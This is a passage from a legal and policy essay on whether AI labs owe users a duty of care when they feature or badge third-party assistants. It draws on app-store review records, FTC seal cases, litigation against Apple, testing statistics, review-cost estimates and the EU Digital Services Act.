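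The man can easily show physical harm. The final requirement is harder, because a careless review usually leaves users no worse off than no review at all. He could argue that the review increased the risk, because a proper one would have kept the assistant off the main page. It would be harder to show that the lab took over the publisher's duty, since OpenAI still expects builders to provide accurate results and their own test cases. Reliance is a more promising argument, because the man may have trusted a badge, or the publisher's staff may have skipped their own tests because they expected the lab to find any mistakes.

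A product can also change after a certifier approves it. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the CJEU held that EU rules on medical devices didn't give certifiers a general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices, but that a certifier had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. If a court treated storefronts the same way, a lab wouldn't be careless just because the server's figure changed after the lab's tests, but it would be careless if it ignored a warning about the new figure.

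In the United States, Section 230 can block an undertaking claim when the dangerous information comes from the builder. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo executive allegedly promised to have them removed, but they stayed up. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claim that Yahoo had undertaken the removal and done it carelessly, because removing content is part of publishing. Section 230 did not bar a claim based on the promise itself. It may therefore give a lab more protection if the lab reviews an assistant badly than if it breaks a specific promise to a user.

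### Seals for checks that nobody made

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. It can act against a misleading seal without proving that a particular person relied on it or was harmed.

ControlScan provided privacy and security seals for websites. The FTC (2010) alleged that it had issued seals with "little or no verification" of the sites' practices. The seals also displayed the current date, although ControlScan reviewed some sites only weekly and did no ongoing review of others. In the settlement, ControlScan agreed to stop misrepresenting its checks and to make its customers take the seals down. Its founder gave up $102,000, and a $750,000 judgment against the company was suspended because it couldn't pay.

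TRUSTe, which certified companies' privacy practices, said on its website that it rechecked every certified company each year. According to the FTC, TRUSTe failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, and the FTC (2015) then approved a final order that prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process. Both companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

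A storefront badge can mislead people in the same ways. If it stays beside a plugin for a year, users may assume the approval is still current, as they might have with ControlScan's date stamp. A plugin's live results can change after review, so a badge reading "Dosage answers tested on 3 March" would be more accurate than "Dosage answers tested".

The FTC's guides on endorsements in advertising, published in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the views of "a party other than the sponsoring advertiser". A lab's badge fits this definition if people see the assistant as the builder's product and the lab as an outside judge. The definition fits less well if they see the badge as the lab's own advertising, but the ban on deception still applies.

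Under the guides in the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), an organisation must use a process that ensures its endorsement fairly reflects its collective judgment. An organisation that presents itself as expert must also use suitable experts or standards. A lab that gave a medical assistant a badge because one employee liked it would not meet these requirements. In one of the guides' examples, a doctor and an advertiser are both liable for a misleading claim about a product's safety and efficacy.

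States can bring similar cases. JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* reports that a jury found Meta liable partly for false statements about children's safety online, under a law that allows fines of up to $5,000 per violation.

### A fake wallet in Apple's "safe and trusted place"

People who sue on their own behalf have more to prove. Hadona Diep and Ryumei Nagao downloaded Toast Plus from Apple's App Store. Diep alleged that it posed as a version of Toast Wallet, a genuine cryptocurrency app, and sent users' account details to thieves. She lost about $5,000, and Nagao lost about $500,000. They sued Apple, which had called the App Store "a safe and trusted place" and said it held apps to "the highest standards for privacy, security, and content".

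In *Diep v. Apple, Inc.* (2022), Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the Northern District of California dismissed all ten claims. She held that Section 230 covered the whole complaint because the plaintiffs had not separated Apple's safety statements from its decision to publish the app. She also enforced Apple's terms, which excluded liability for harm from using other companies' apps.

In *Diep v. Apple, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit treated the claims separately and held that Section 230 barred seven of them, including those for negligence, computer fraud and wiretapping, because they were based on Apple approving Toast Plus, monitoring it or failing to remove it. Two of the seven alleged poor data security, but the plaintiffs hadn't shown how their losses were independent of Apple's role as a publisher.

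The other three claims, under consumer protection laws, concerned what Apple had said about its store and its review process. Apple had written those statements itself, so Section 230 didn't apply. Apple's terms didn't protect it either, because a company can't disclaim liability for its own false, misleading or fraudulent statements.

The complaint was still inadequate because Diep and Nagao hadn't explained why Apple's statements would mislead a reasonable consumer, whether the statements had led them to download the app, or why it was reasonable to rely on them. The judges let the plaintiffs rewrite the three claims and expressed no view on whether the claims should succeed. The decision isn't binding precedent.

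Three other people had the same difficulty in *Kapil v. Apple, Inc.* (2025), in the Northern District of California. They had lost money through fake cryptocurrency apps, in one case more than $1.2 million, and complained that Apple had described its apps as vetted and safe. Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case but allowed them to amend their complaint, because they hadn't identified which statements each of them read, when they read them, or how the statements affected their decisions.

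The plaintiffs in *Ramirez et al v Apple Inc* (2026) say they lost about $1.8 million to a fake version of Sparrow, a Bitcoin wallet that has no iPhone version. They quote Apple as saying that it reviews every app "to help ensure it's free of malware and accurately represented to users", a much more specific claim than "a safe and trusted place". In January 2024, more than a year before the thefts, Sparrow's developer complained publicly that a fake was still in the store weeks after he reported it. Apple says it acted swiftly to remove the imitations and close the accounts behind them, according to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Lawsuit Over Fake Bitcoin Wallet Scam in App Store* (2026).

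The *Ramirez* complaint includes a claim for negligent misrepresentation, but the theory in *Hanberry* won't help the plaintiffs recover stolen money. They will also have to connect Apple's statements to their own downloads. A badge can make that connection easier to prove than general advertising, because it appears beside the assistant when someone chooses one, and the lab's records may show who saw the badge.

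### Which words assert a check

OpenAI has used several phrases that could influence someone choosing an assistant, but only some of them assert that anyone checked it.

| OpenAI's wording | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| **"Useful and impactful"** | OpenAI thinks well of the GPT |
| **"Curated by OpenAI"** | OpenAI chose the plugin, for unstated reasons |
| **"Verified individuals or organizations"** | OpenAI checked the builder's identity |
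| **"Human and automated review"** | OpenAI has a process for checking whether GPTs follow its policies |
| **"Quality and safety standards"** | Apps must meet those standards before publication, which implies a check |
| **"OpenAI Verified"** | OpenAI reviewed the plugin for quality, reliability and usefulness |

"Useful and impactful" is probably too vague to rely on for a dose. Courts tend to discount general praise because reasonable people do, and nobody can test whether a GPT is impactful. "Checked against official dose limits" would be different because it is either true or false. Vague words can still count when a company claims to have examined the product, as Hearst did when it called the shoes "good ones". OpenAI described its review system on the same page as its first featured GPTs, so readers might assume those GPTs had been thoroughly examined. However, OpenAI made the more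 limited claim that the review would help ensure GPTs followed its policies.

The phrase "quality and safety standards" is closer to a promise, but OpenAI applied it to every published app, not just the featured ones. Someone who takes "safety" to mean that a pharmacist checked the doses would be adding something OpenAI didn't say.

The "OpenAI Verified" badge is the strongest claim because it applies to particular plugins and OpenAI says what it reviewed. OpenAI's plugin guidelines list the requirement that results be accurate under the heading "Quality and reliability", which would weaken any argument that "reliability" only means the plugin runs without errors. A man who took twelve tablets on a verified plugin's advice could cite that heading to argue that the badge covered the dose.

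The guidelines also describe the plugin ecosystem as "built on trust" and tell builders that people come to ChatGPT and Codex expecting safe experiences. These statements would help an injured user show that OpenAI could foresee people relying on its approval, which was an important part of the reasoning in *Hanberry*, even though they are addressed to builders and don't claim that OpenAI checks plugins.

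### What a disclaimer can do

A disclaimer is most effective when it changes what people believe before they use the assistant. Suppose the lab writes beside the badge, "We tested the connection to this plugin. We did not check its medical advice." A user who reads this can't reasonably claim the lab led him to believe that experts had tested the doses. The same disclaimer on a help page is much less effective, because people may not see it before they use the assistant.

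A general warning that chatbots make mistakes is weaker, because the man could still reasonably think a badge marks the assistants that someone has checked for mistakes. A disclaimer also can't contradict the main claim. If the badge reads "Safety tested", small print admitting that nobody tests for safety doesn't make it honest.

Terms of service limit what an injured person can recover, whatever he believed. In *Diep*, the Ninth Circuit noted that California and Maryland generally enforce such limits against negligence claims but restrict how far they can excuse a company's own fraud or misconduct. A lab that honestly believed its badge but had tested carelessly might therefore get some protection from its terms. It shouldn't rely on that protection when someone is physically injured, since Hearst's refund clause didn't protect Hearst. Terms between a lab and its users also don't prevent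 the FTC from taking action over a misleading badge.

### Google Play's award to Character.AI

In November 2023, Google Play named Character.AI the US winner of its "Best with AI" award. This case is harder to judge than a place on a main page, because Google ranked the app above its rivals but made no claim about safety in the award's title.

Google could cite *Yanase* and argue that the award was for how well the app used AI, not for whether it was safe for a vulnerable teenager. A parent could cite *Hanberry* and answer that safety is part of what makes a chatbot good, and that people expect the company running an app store to know more about apps than they do. Google probably has the better argument if the parent can cite only the award. The parent's argument would be stronger if Google had also said its judges checked the winners for safety.

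No court appears to have ruled on the award, and no plaintiff appears to have claimed that they chose the app because of it. Sewell Setzer started using Character.AI in April 2023, seven months before Google announced the winners. The claim against Google that Judge Conway let proceed in his mother's case was about Google's alleged part in building the app.

Parents could reasonably take a category name like "Family" to mean that someone considered the games in it suitable for children, which they have much less reason to infer from an award like "Best." New Mexico's attorney general sued the game developer Tiny Lab and several advertising companies, including Google, over the collection of children's data. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, explains that the state also brought a separate unfair-practices claim against Google over the Play Store, which had carried Tiny Lab's games in its Family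 section. Google settled and agreed to revise its policies for family apps, according to Kelley Drye's *New Mexico Attorney General Settles Google Children's Privacy Cases*.

### Trust that no court would enforce

The plaintiffs in *Kapil* may have come to trust the App Store after years of advertising without remembering any particular slogan. Courts require plaintiffs to identify a specific statement they relied on, partly because anyone who loses money could otherwise claim to have relied on something. That is a good reason to require proof in court, but it doesn't show that Apple owed the *Kapil* plaintiffs nothing.

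In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that even people who have made no promise must take care not to create reasonable but false expectations about what they will do, if others could suffer a significant loss by relying on them. Someone who has carelessly created such an expectation must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning may be enough.

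If a lab knows that a label in its storefront leads users to reasonably believe someone has tested the doses an assistant recommends, it has a duty either to test them or to make clear that it hasn't. It doesn't have to guarantee every answer. The duty is more demanding for a painkiller assistant than for one that writes poems, because someone who wrongly believes the painkiller doses were tested can take too much and destroy his liver.

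One objection is that users are responsible for their own assumptions. "Featured" doesn't mean "tested", and the man could have read the packet before taking twelve tablets. If labs were responsible for every conclusion people drew from a label, they might stop recommending assistants, and users would lose a helpful way to find good ones.

This objection applies to a duty to correct every misunderstanding, but not to a duty to correct a common one that the lab knows about and benefits from. A lab attracts users and builders by making its storefront seem trustworthy, and it can easily ask people what they take its labels to mean. If many of them wrongly believe that featured health assistants have passed a medical check, it is unfair for the lab to benefit from that belief while users bear the risk.

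How useful a warning is depends on what people can do with it. Someone choosing a poetry assistant can read a few of its poems and judge them. Most people can't judge a dose that way, so a notice that nobody has checked the dose helps them only if they look it up elsewhere. If the lab knows that many won't, it should test the doses an assistant gives before featuring it.

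## What app store review has caught and missed

A lab that tests the doses a painkiller assistant recommends before featuring it will still miss some errors, and negligence law requires only reasonable care. Apple has reviewed other companies' apps since 2008. Its record and those of a few other companies that certify outsiders' products give some idea of what a lab's reviewers could catch.

### A few minutes per app

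The App Store opened with about 500 apps, and Apple soon regretted some of its approvals, including two apps that hid nothing from reviewers. In August 2008 it approved I Am Rich, which cost $999.99 and only displayed a glowing red gem. Eight people bought it before Apple removed it. In April 2009 Apple approved Baby Shaker, a game in which the player silenced a crying baby by shaking the phone, and then apologised for it.

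In summer 2009, Apple told the US communications regulator that it had 40 full-time reviewers, received 8,500 new apps and updates a week, and had at least two people look at each one (Elmer-DeWitt, 2009, *40 staffers. 2 reviews. 8,500 iPhone apps per week*). A CNET journalist calculated that this left each reviewer about six minutes per app.

More details about app review came out when Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple over its control of the App Store. 9to5Mac's *App store review process has over 500 human experts* reports that by 2019 Apple was receiving 4.8 million submissions a year and rejecting 36% of them. If 500 reviewers shared that work equally over 230 eight-hour days, each would have about 11 minutes per submission. The software developer David Heinemeier Hansson, quoted in *Apple and Epic’s Proposed Findings of Fact* (2021), said reviewers handled more than that,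 50 to 100 apps a day, and spent less than a minute on some. According to iMore's *Apple says less than 1% of app rejections appealed by developers*, Trystan Kosmynka, a senior App Store manager, testified that the last app he reviewed took him five minutes.

Some people at Apple doubted that this was enough. Eric Friedman, who ran its fraud engineering unit, said the review team was "bringing a plastic butter knife to a gun fight". He also compared App Review to the person who greets passengers with a garland at a Hawaiian airport, rather than the drug-sniffing dog. These remarks may overstate the problem, because Epic chose them to help its own case and Friedman's job was to think about sophisticated attackers, who are the hardest to catch. Still, five minutes is long enough to check that an app matches its description, but not to find out what it does when someone is trying to hide it.

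### What the court found

Epic's expert witness, the computer scientist James Mickens, testified that App Review provided only "minimal additional security", Courthouse News reported. In her *Epic v. Apple order* (2021), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers gave App Review more credit. The iPhone's operating system blocks much malicious software, but it can't detect that an app labeled Microsoft Word is a fake, or that a tic-tac-toe game has no reason to request health data. She found that human reviewers can catch these problems, and that this matters because most attacks work by tricking people.

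She also found that Apple had limited ability to stop what the court called "Jekyll and Hyde" apps, which change their behaviour after approval. She considered the overall error rate fairly small, citing testimony from Apple's former head of app review that it was around 15% in 2015.

That 15% is hard to interpret because a reviewer can err by approving a bad app or by rejecting a good one, and the order doesn't separate the two. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that rejection rates don't help either, since Apple may have rejected apps for bad reasons as well as good ones. An error rate that seems small for games would be alarming for assistants that recommend medication doses.

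The order is of limited use as a standard of care because it came from an antitrust case. The court had to decide whether security justified Apple's restrictions on competitors, not whether Apple had been careless towards a user. Gonzalez Rogers noted that she had no evidence of what normal app review should look like, and added that "perfection is not practical nor the business norm". She also observed that Apple had first imagined a highly curated store, but that with about 2 million apps, curation had come to mean only that an app complied with the guidelines. This helps labs argue that listing an assistant isn't a recommendation.

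### Bad apps in prominent places

Bad apps have also reached the parts of the store that Apple used to promote apps. In 2012 an imitation of the game *Temple Run* topped the App Store charts. Phil Schiller, then Apple's head of marketing, complained in a furious email to colleagues that the app had no screenshots, "garbage marketing text, and almost all 1-star ratings" (MacRumors, *Phil Schiller on App Store Knockoffs in 2012*, 2021). Epic Games (2021) cites Apple documents about a fake sequel to *Minecraft* that reached the top five paid apps in the United States in January 2016. Apple removed it, but three months later another fake was second among paid iPad apps in the UK.

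These apps rose through popularity charts, so nobody at Apple had to pick them. But Apple could have caught them with very little work. An employee who read the top 20 entries in each main chart every morning would have noticed a *Temple Run* imitation with one-star ratings.

App Store review was still missing scams in 2021, when the Washington Post examined the 1,000 highest-earning apps and judged that nearly 2% were scams, which had taken an estimated $48 million from customers. That year, Apple's editors in Australia recommended a set of slime simulators, including one that charged about 13 Australian dollars a week. Critics called that app a scam, although it did provide the simulation it offered. This suggests that editors can choose an app because it is fun without checking how it makes money.

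Paid placement has failed more seriously. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, counted 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in the App Store that could make sexualised images of women from ordinary photographs, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Both companies prohibit such "nudify" apps. In a second investigation that spring, *Dangerous by Design*, the group searched both stores for seven terms, such as "undress" and "face swap", and tested the top ten results for each. It found that 18 of 46 apps in Apple's store and 20 of 49 on Google Play could undress a woman or put her face on a naked body.

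For three of the Apple searches, the first result was an advertisement for one of these apps. Apple sells and places those ads itself. After hearing from the group and Bloomberg, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. EPIC (2026) reports that in May a coalition of 55 organisations called on state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies.

The researchers searched for what the stores prohibit, so the failure rate of about 40% is a poor guide to the stores as a whole. Many of the apps were general photo editors that worked as described, and a quick review would have missed the problem unless the reviewer uploaded a picture and asked for prohibited content. One developer, whose app used the Grok model from Elon Musk's company xAI, told the Tech Transparency Project that he "had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". The builder of a custom assistant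 could easily be just as unaware of what the underlying model can produce.

### Apple's figures for 2025

Apple publishes yearly totals for what it stops. All the figures in Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) are its own:

| What Apple reports for 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| **Submissions reviewed** | More than 9.1 million |
| **Submissions rejected** | More than 2 million |
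| **Rejected for privacy violations** | More than 443,000 |
| **Rejected as spam, copies or misleading** | More than 371,000 |
| **Removed for changing after approval, with intent to defraud** | Nearly 59,000 |
| **Deceptive apps kept out of search results** | Nearly 7,800 |
| **Apps kept off the charts** | About 11,500 |

Apple's reviewers clearly stop a great deal, but these figures count only what Apple caught, and nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing what it missed. Apple rejected 36% of submissions in 2019 and roughly 22% in 2025. Developers may have got better at following the rules, or reviewers may have become more lenient as submissions nearly doubled. The $2.2 billion in the headline mostly concerns stolen cards and other payment fraud, so it doesn't measure app review.

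The 59,000 removals are the most relevant number for assistants. Those apps passed review as something like a calculator or a puzzle, and then changed. Apple doesn't report how long they stayed in the store or how many people they cheated.

Apple also holds apps in its Kids category to extra requirements, including limits on advertising, and in 2025 it rejected more than 5,000 apps submitted to the category. A lab could likewise set stricter rules for the assistants it features than for others.

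### Certified skills, sealed websites and featured extensions

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by submitting products they know break the rules. For *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng and colleagues built 234 Alexa skills that violated Amazon's content or privacy rules and submitted them for certification. Amazon approved 193 on the first attempt and rejected the other 41, but approved those too after they were resubmitted. The researchers also tested 825 children's skills already in the store and found that 52, or about 6%, broke the rules.

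The first result, 234 out of 234, measures how well Amazon's certification worked against someone determined to get through. Most builders aren't trying to break the rules, so a far smaller share of real skills would be harmful. But the 6% came from ordinary skills in a category where Amazon had good reason to be careful.

Certification can even be a sign that a site is less trustworthy. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites certified by TRUSTe, the privacy certifier that later settled with the FTC, with other popular sites. Using ratings from a service that tested sites for spam and unwanted software, he found that 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. He argued that this happened because sites with doubtful reputations have more to gain from buying a seal, and TRUSTe's standards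 were too lax to keep them out.

OpenAI avoids part of this problem because builders can't apply or pay to have a plugin featured. The problem would return if builders learned to get onto the main page by flattering users into giving high satisfaction scores.

Google gives some extensions in its Chrome Web Store a "Featured" badge after its staff evaluate them by hand, but the badge can remain after an update changes what the extension does. In December 2025 the security firm Koi Security reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a featured extension with more than 6 million users, had been copying people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. Koi traced the copying to an update from July 2025. The extension kept its badge after the update, and the browsers of people who had chosen it because of the badge installed the new code automatically.

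### Prohibited GPTs on the front page

OpenAI had similar trouble with the GPT Store, which opened in 2024. The company prohibited GPTs that enabled academic dishonesty, but within months Humanizer Pro, a tool that rewrote AI-generated text to evade detectors, ranked second in the Writing category, according to *GPT Store Shows Lax Moderation*, a summary of a TechCrunch survey.

That September, Gizmodo's reporters found more than 100 GPTs that appeared to break OpenAI's rules. *Porn Generators, Cheating Tools, and ‘Expert’ Medical Advice* names three that were on the store's front page on 2 September: a therapist, a fitness and diet coach with a claimed PhD, and BypassGPT, which helped students evade AI detectors and had more than 50,000 uses. OpenAI removed the pornography generators, deepfake tools and betting advisers after Gizmodo sent it the list. Many of the cheating and medical GPTs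 stayed, and some were still on the front page when the article came out.

Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI "featured" these GPTs, but its screenshots show the medical and cheating tools in lists of the most popular ones, and the article doesn't list any of them among OpenAI's staff picks. This difference affects how much OpenAI's staff probably knew about them before September. It matters much less afterwards, because by then OpenAI had a list of names and could have removed those GPTs from its front page in minutes.

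### How OpenAI reviews plugins now

OpenAI's review process for plugins is more thorough than the GPT Store's was. Builders upload a package, and OpenAI runs automated checks on its description and any written skills. If the plugin uses a server, builders must prove they control the web domain and let OpenAI scan the server's tools. They must fix setup and validation errors before submitting, but they can pass other automated findings to the review team. They also supply a video and, if users have to sign in, a test account with sample data.

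According to OpenAI, common reasons for rejection include a server that reviewers can't reach, a test case that gives the wrong result, and a plugin that returns personal data its privacy policy doesn't mention. Reviewers also reject tools labelled as read-only when they can change or delete something. These checks are useful, and a lab can make them without knowing anything about medicine.

Unlike a custom GPT's instructions, a plugin's written skills can't change until a new version passes review. Tools on a server are checked continuously instead. Users can't reach a new tool until it passes, and if a builder changes a tool's description, the old one stays in use until the new one passes.

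None of this covers what the server returns. OpenAI tells builders that server changes "take effect before a scan can discover or approve them". In August 2020, Epic Games switched on its own payment system inside the approved *Fortnite* app. The feature was already in the code that Apple had reviewed, but it was inactive until Epic's server sent a signal. Epic had used the same method to turn on hundreds of other features.

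A dishonest builder can hide bad behaviour from reviewers instead of adding it after approval. The app developer Kosta Eleftheriou described an iPhone game that turned into an online casino when he connected through Turkey. A plugin's server could similarly detect a reviewer's test account and give it only correct answers. A lab can make this harder by testing from ordinary accounts at unpredictable times.

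### Why nobody can test every conversation

A chatbot is harder to test than a calculator app with a limited number of buttons, because it accepts anything a person can type. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^60 possible 20-word messages, and although most are nonsense, the rest are still far too many to test. The answer also depends on what the user said earlier, and the model may answer the same question differently the next time.

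Passing a few tests is weak evidence that an assistant is reliable. OpenAI asks for five cases in which a plugin should work. An assistant that gets 13% of dosage questions wrong would still have about a 50% chance (0.87^5) of answering five randomly chosen ones correctly. That chance can be much higher if the builder picks the questions.

Larger tests help, up to a point. If an assistant gets 1% or more of its answers wrong, a test of 300 random questions has at least a 95% chance of exposing at least one wrong answer. But an assistant that passes could still have an error rate close to 1%, which would mean about 500 wrong answers a month over 50,000 conversations. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the tester would need about 30,000 correct answers in a row, and would have to start again whenever the model or the server changed.

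Testers can get more out of 300 questions by choosing ones where a wrong answer could be dangerous. They could take 20 common painkillers, ask about five kinds of patient, such as a child or someone who drinks heavily, and phrase each question in three ways. That test would almost certainly expose a dosage table that lists 6 grams instead of 4. It would probably miss a mistake that appears only late in a long conversation about something else. A lab that ran the test and missed the late mistake would still have a good case that it had taken reasonable care, but a lab that missed the dosage error would not.

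### How many harmful assistants get through

A simple calculation shows how much even a good review leaves behind. Assume that 2% of the assistants builders submit are harmful, that reviewers catch 80% of those, and that they never reject a safe one. Out of 1,000 submissions, 20 are harmful. Reviewers catch 16 and approve the other four along with 980 safe ones. The share of harmful assistants among those approved is

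4 ÷ 984 ≈ 0.4%,

or about 4 in every 1,000.

All of these inputs are assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on the catch rate. Amazon's certifiers rejected 41 of Cheng and colleagues' 234 skills, or 17.5%, when they were first submitted. At that rate, the harmful share would be about 1.7%, only slightly below the original 2%. Wrongly rejecting some safe assistants hardly affects the share, but if reviewers rejected 5% of them, 49 honest builders in every 1,000 submissions would be turned away.

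At a rate of 0.4%, a lab that featured 500 approved assistants at random would promote about two harmful ones, and those two would gain far more users than they would have had otherwise. The 782-GPT study suggests that choosing by popularity wouldn't help much. A second review that caught 80% of what the first had missed would reduce the expected number from two to 0.4. It might catch fewer, because the harmful assistants that got past the first reviewers are likely to be the harder ones to spot.

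### What a deeper review would cost

Labs can afford a quick automated check of millions of assistants, but not a close look at each one. Rodriguez and colleagues' tests cost roughly $0.0125 per GPT in model fees. Five minutes of a person's time costs $1.25 at $15 an hour. A more serious review might take a specialist, such as a pharmacist, ten hours at $100 an hour. The table applies these prices to 3 million assistants, the number of GPTs that users had made by January 2024, and to a featured set of 500.

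| Type of review | Cost per assistant | 3 million assistants | 500 featured assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated test with five prompts** | $0.0125 | $37,500 | $6.25 |
| **Five minutes by a person** | $1.25 | $3.75 million | $625 |
| **Ten hours by a specialist** | $1,000 | $3 billion | $500,000 |

No lab would have to review all 3 million GPTs, because most of them were never in the store. The $15 wage is low for the United States, and neither figure includes managers, software or appeals. Even if the real costs were five times higher, a specialist review of the featured set would cost less than five-minute checks of everything. A specialist would also be far more likely to notice a wrong dose than a person with five minutes and no medical training.

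A lab could use automated tests to catch changes made after approval. Asking 300 questions instead of five would raise the price to about $0.75 per assistant, so testing all 500 featured assistants every day would cost $375 a day, or about $137,000 a year. If the publisher's server started returning 6 grams on a Tuesday, the lab could take the painkiller assistant off its main page by Wednesday. The test would need a list of correct answers, which the specialist could write during the first review.

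Some featured assistants need less than ten hours of review. A bad poetry assistant wastes only a few minutes of a user's time, so the lab could spend most of its review budget on health, finance and products for children. Gonzalez Rogers thought it plausible that an app store run by Disney would screen apps more strictly than Apple does. A lab's main page features few enough assistants that the lab could screen them that strictly too.

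### Whether liability would discourage review

The main objection to holding labs responsible is that it could make users less safe. If a lab has to pay when its reviewers miss something, it may review less, so that it knows and promises less, or it may stop featuring assistants. *Stratton Oakmont* gave American websites an incentive to review less in 1995, and the CJEU's *AGCOM* ruling may be giving European hosts the same incentive.

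A good reply to the first half of the objection is that the duty can come from featuring an assistant, whether or not the lab reviewed it. A lab would then gain nothing by not reviewing the assistants it features, because it would owe users a reasonable check of them anyway. It could still review the rest of its store without taking on the same duty there. Labs also have commercial reasons to keep reviewing. The *Epic v. Apple order* cites Apple surveys in which 50% to 62% of users in most countries called security and privacy an important part of their decision to buy an iPhone.

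A lab could avoid the duty that comes with featuring assistants by featuring fewer of them. How bad that would be depends on how much safer featured assistants are than the others. If the lab picks them for popularity and tests them no more than the rest, people would lose some convenience but very little protection without the list. If its staff already tend to choose careful, well-known publishers, people who have to search on their own for an assistant to answer questions about painkillers may end up with a worse one.

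Cost alone shouldn't drive many labs to that point. A lab that won't spend $1,000 to check a medical assistant before sending thousands of people to it probably shouldn't recommend it. But a lab might save money by featuring only large organisations that have their own experts. OpenAI's first picks already tended to come from such organisations, and a strict duty could make it even harder for a small builder to be noticed.

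A duty limited to staff picks would encourage labs to replace them with popularity charts and argue that a formula had chosen the assistants. It would also have missed the prohibited GPTs that Gizmodo found. Charts change too quickly for a ten-hour review of every new entry, but a lab can run automated tests on assistants that are rising and have someone look over the top of the list each day. Apple already keeps thousands of apps off its charts.

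How strict the duty is matters as much as what it covers. If a lab had to pay for every error in a featured assistant, however carefully it had tested, better testing would reduce its bills, but it would still be liable for a one-in-10,000 mistake. It might then be sensible to drop health assistants from the main page. If the law requires only reasonable care, the lab can defend itself by showing which test questions it asked, when it last asked them, and how quickly it acted on complaints.

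## Duties that cover the whole store, whatever it features

A lab can test each featured assistant with reasonable care and still run a storefront that sends many people to bad advice. Its ranking might favour confident answers over correct ones, or a fault in the base model might affect every health assistant at once. Liability law addresses such problems through individual injury claims. Systemic duties cover how a service selects and spreads content at scale, and a regulator can enforce them without an injured claimant or proof that any particular item is unlawful.

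The EU's main systemic duties are in the DSA. Its list of systemic risks includes the spread of illegal content, but also harm to public health and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The publisher's wrong table in the painkiller example may therefore be part of a risk that a lab has to manage even if the table is lawful.

### Which services have which duties

| DSA article | What the company must do | Who has to do it |
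|---|---|---|
| **27** | Explain the main criteria behind its recommendations | Online platforms, except the smallest |
| **34** | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them | Very large platforms and search engines |
| **35** | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | Very large platforms and search engines |
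| **37** | Pay for an independent audit every year | Very large platforms and search engines |
| **38** | Offer a version of each recommendation system that doesn't use profiling | Very large platforms and search engines |
| **40** | Give regulators and approved researchers access to data | Very large platforms and search engines |

An online platform is a hosting service that spreads its users' information to the public. The smallest platforms are those run by companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. A platform becomes "very large" when it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission designates it.

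Article 27 requires a platform's terms to explain in plain language which criteria matter most and why. Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* explains that the platform needn't reveal each criterion's weight, and that Article 27 doesn't apply to search engines. OpenAI already tells builders that it looks for usefulness and high user satisfaction. Under Article 27, a storefront would have to give users a similar explanation, including why satisfaction matters so much.

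The DSA defines a recommendation system as one that is at least partly automated, so Article 27 covers a popularity chart but may not cover a list that employees choose entirely by hand. Articles 34 and 35 cover both, because they apply to the design and functioning of the whole service. The Article 34 risk assessment must also consider deliberate manipulation, such as fake accounts that push an assistant up a chart.

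The auditors must be independent and, according to the Council of the European Union's text, can't have sold the company other services on the same subject in the previous 12 months. Unless their opinion is fully positive, the company has a month to adopt their recommendations or justify not doing so.

Under Article 40, researchers could ask for data on which plugins a chatbot suggests to people with medical questions. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that researchers without formal approval can also get data publicly accessible on the service's interface.

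The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking these rules. None of that money goes to people like the man who took too much paracetamol. Article 54 lets users seek compensation for damage that a breach of the DSA caused, but he would have to show, for example, that a proper assessment of the lab's ranking would have prevented his injury.

### What the Commission has asked Apple and Google

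App stores have had these duties for three years. *Commission designates first set of Very Large Online Platforms and Search Engines* (European Commission, 2023) lists Apple's App Store and Google Play among the first 17 platforms the Commission designated.

In December 2023 the Commission asked Apple and Google how they had identified the systemic risks of their stores and how they explained their recommendations. In September 2025 it asked what they did about fraudulent apps, such as fake banking apps, and in October it asked how they stopped minors from downloading harmful apps, including gambling and "nudify" apps. The Commission could ask these questions without first finding a child who had been harmed, and they weren't limited to apps the companies had featured.

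A request for information isn't an accusation. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) lists the main enforcement steps up to August 2026, and none is against either app store. The list includes fines for X, Temu and AliExpress and preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok.

The most relevant case for a storefront is Temu, an online marketplace that the Commission fined €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the systemic risks posed by illegal products. In its preliminary findings a year earlier, the Commission had criticised Temu for relying on general information about the industry instead of details of its own marketplace. A lab would make the same mistake if it submitted a general account of the dangers of chatbots without any data on what its own storefront promotes.

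### Zalando and the "highly curated" store

A lab might argue that it doesn't need any of this because it reviews every assistant and features only a few. The fashion retailer Zalando made a similar argument about its online shop. It told Reuters, in a report by Foo Yun Chee, that its "highly curated business model" didn't present a systemic risk of spreading harmful or illegal content from third parties.

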